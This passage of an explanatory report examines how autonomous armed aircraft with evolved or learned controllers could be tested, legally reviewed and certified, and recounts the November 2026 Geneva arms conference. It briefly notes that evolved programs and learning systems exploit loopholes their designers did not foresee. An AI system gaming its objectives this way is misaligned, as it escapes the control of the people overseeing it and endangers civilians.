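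There is also pressure to approve some weapons faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a November 2026 memo that aims to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes. The memo concerns counter-drone weapons, not armed aircraft in general. A faster process can be safe if it removes waiting time, but skipping tests in unusual conditions would be a serious problem for an evolved controller.

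### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also obliges member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine belong to the protocol. The United States does not, but it has carried out its own legal reviews of new weapons since the 1970s.

To judge whether an aircraft can distinguish soldiers from civilians, the lawyers reviewing it need its error rates and the conditions in which testers measured them. An evolved controller makes this harder because it may bring the camera to angles that the testers never tried. Article 36 does not prescribe any test or level of confidence, so two states could review the same aircraft, reach opposite conclusions and both comply. States also need not publish their findings.

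### Flight clearance and the trust given to pilots

An armed aircraft must also be safe to fly. Specialists in each technical area review the evidence before the Naval Air Systems Command clears a US naval aircraft for flight. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (Costello and Xu, 2020) explains that this clearance assumes a qualified person will operate the aircraft. At the time, the Navy had no approved process for clearing an aircraft that responds to situations nobody had programmed it for.

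Pilots qualify differently. Before naval helicopter pilots may command an aircraft, they must, among other things, pass 17 training events in landing at unprepared sites, with 36 hours of flying. The commanding officer then decides whether to trust their judgement when things go wrong. Seventeen successes alone support only a failure rate below 16 per cent, but the officer also knows that the candidate wants to survive, understands the purpose of the landing and shares other people's common sense. None of this is true of an evolved controller, so it needs stronger evidence than a pilot does.

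Costello and Xu propose a way around the problem for helicopter landings. The controller may choose its own landing site as long as it stays inside an approved envelope of conditions, such as site size and wind. At the edge of the envelope, it must switch to behaviour that people fixed in advance. They used a theorem-proving program to check the specification, which sets out for officials what the aircraft "will not do". Four senior naval officers judged the procedure adequate, provided that its assumptions were valid. The method would suit a height limit on an evolved controller, but not a rule about targets, which has no envelope that instruments can measure.

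### Civil standards for learned software

Civil authorities don't certify military aircraft, but their standards provide a useful comparison. For the most critical airliner software, the main standard, DO-178C, expects engineers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and each piece of code back to a requirement. They must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the rule "fire only if there is permission and the target is inside the area", three tests are enough:

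| Permission | Inside the area | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fires |
| No | Yes | Does not fire |
| Yes | No | Does not fire |

Engineers could test every branch of an evolved program tree in this way, but they would struggle to trace the branches to requirements, because nobody wrote the branches to meet any. A few tests can run every line of a neural network's code and still reveal little about its behaviour, which depends on the connection strengths.

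The European Union Aviation Safety Agency therefore published separate guidance on machine learning, with a second issue in March 2024. Developers must define the conditions in which the software will work, show that their data represent those conditions and test the software on data they have kept apart. The guidance covers software that learns from collected data but does not yet cover reinforcement learning. An evolved controller fits it awkwardly because it is developed in a simulator instead of from collected data, so its makers would have to show that the simulator represents real flight.

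### If the controller changes after approval

An evolved controller might change when its makers rerun the evolution on the ground to deal with a new threat, or when it adapts during a mission.

Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after changes to a weapon, to ensure that its safety features still work. Testers must look for new operating states and for changes in how the system moves between states. For a finite-state machine like Greenwood and Song's, they could compare the old and new lists of states. A re-evolved neural network has no such list, and every connection might differ from the approved version, so it would be safer to treat the network as a new controller.

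The directive also requires new tests for changes caused by machine learning. An aircraft that changes its own software over enemy territory can't return to the test range before using the new software, so its makers would have to test every permitted change beforehand.

| Check | Controller re-evolved on the ground | Controller adapts in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | New tests, and new senior reviews if the algorithms differ enough to change the risks | New tests after a change, which is impractical during a mission |
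| Legal weapons review | New review if the change affects what the weapon does or how forces use it | Reviewers would have to assess all permitted changes in advance |
| US naval flight clearance | New clearance for new software | No approved process in 2020 |
| European civil guidance | New evidence for the changed software | Outside the guidance, which covers only software that is fixed before approval |

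In its 2024 plan for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration also distinguishes "learned" software, which is fixed, from "learning" software, which keeps changing.

### What happened in Geneva

All these rules leave each government to decide how much evidence is enough. In November 2026, states met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate shared rules, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

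*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term delegates struggled to explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

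A group of government experts will work on that instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will not decide whether to make it binding until the experts finish drafting it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The decision creates no new duty to test a weapon or prove anything about it.

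### Is existing law enough?

Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to new prohibitions. Their case has some force, because the law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, as well as attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires. A commander who launches an aircraft without good evidence about what it will hit may already be breaking the law. Some lawyers also argue that those who deploy an autonomous weapon remain responsible for what it does and for the precautions taken beforehand.

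A badly drafted ban would also cover useful weapons. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) argues that responsible governments could use autonomous weapons to intercept threats and reduce risks to their own forces. But it finds the existing rules too vague for weapons that select their own targets, and calls for shared standards and investigations after incidents.

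The case for a ban begins with the difficulty of predicting what autonomous weapons will do. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that learning systems can exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, while attackers are legally expected to judge the likely harm in advance. Criminal law generally requires intent, but in Zaporizhzhia the operators had chosen a type of target, not the people who died. If a drone flies without a link, investigators may be unable to learn what its sensors detected. Experience with evolved programs supports the concern about prediction, since even careful researchers failed to foresee many loopholes.

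Defenders of existing law can answer that gunners can't predict exactly where a shell will land either. But armies have measured how widely shells scatter, so a gunner can estimate the danger to a house 200 metres from the target. A commander would need similar figures for an autonomous aircraft, and no government has published any.

Much would depend on how a ban defined "unpredictable". If an evolved controller flies an aircraft in ways that nobody can foresee, but an interlock cuts power to its weapon everywhere except over an empty stretch of sea, the area in which it can do harm is still predictable. People wrote Patriot's rules and could read them, yet it shot down aircraft that its crews were supposed to protect. A ban on evolved or learned software would forbid the aircraft with the interlock and allow Patriot. A ban based on effects would make more sense, but inspectors would need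 test results that states now keep secret.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. They would not need the consent of Russia or the United States, but the treaty would bind neither country unless it joined. Neither has joined the landmine treaty.
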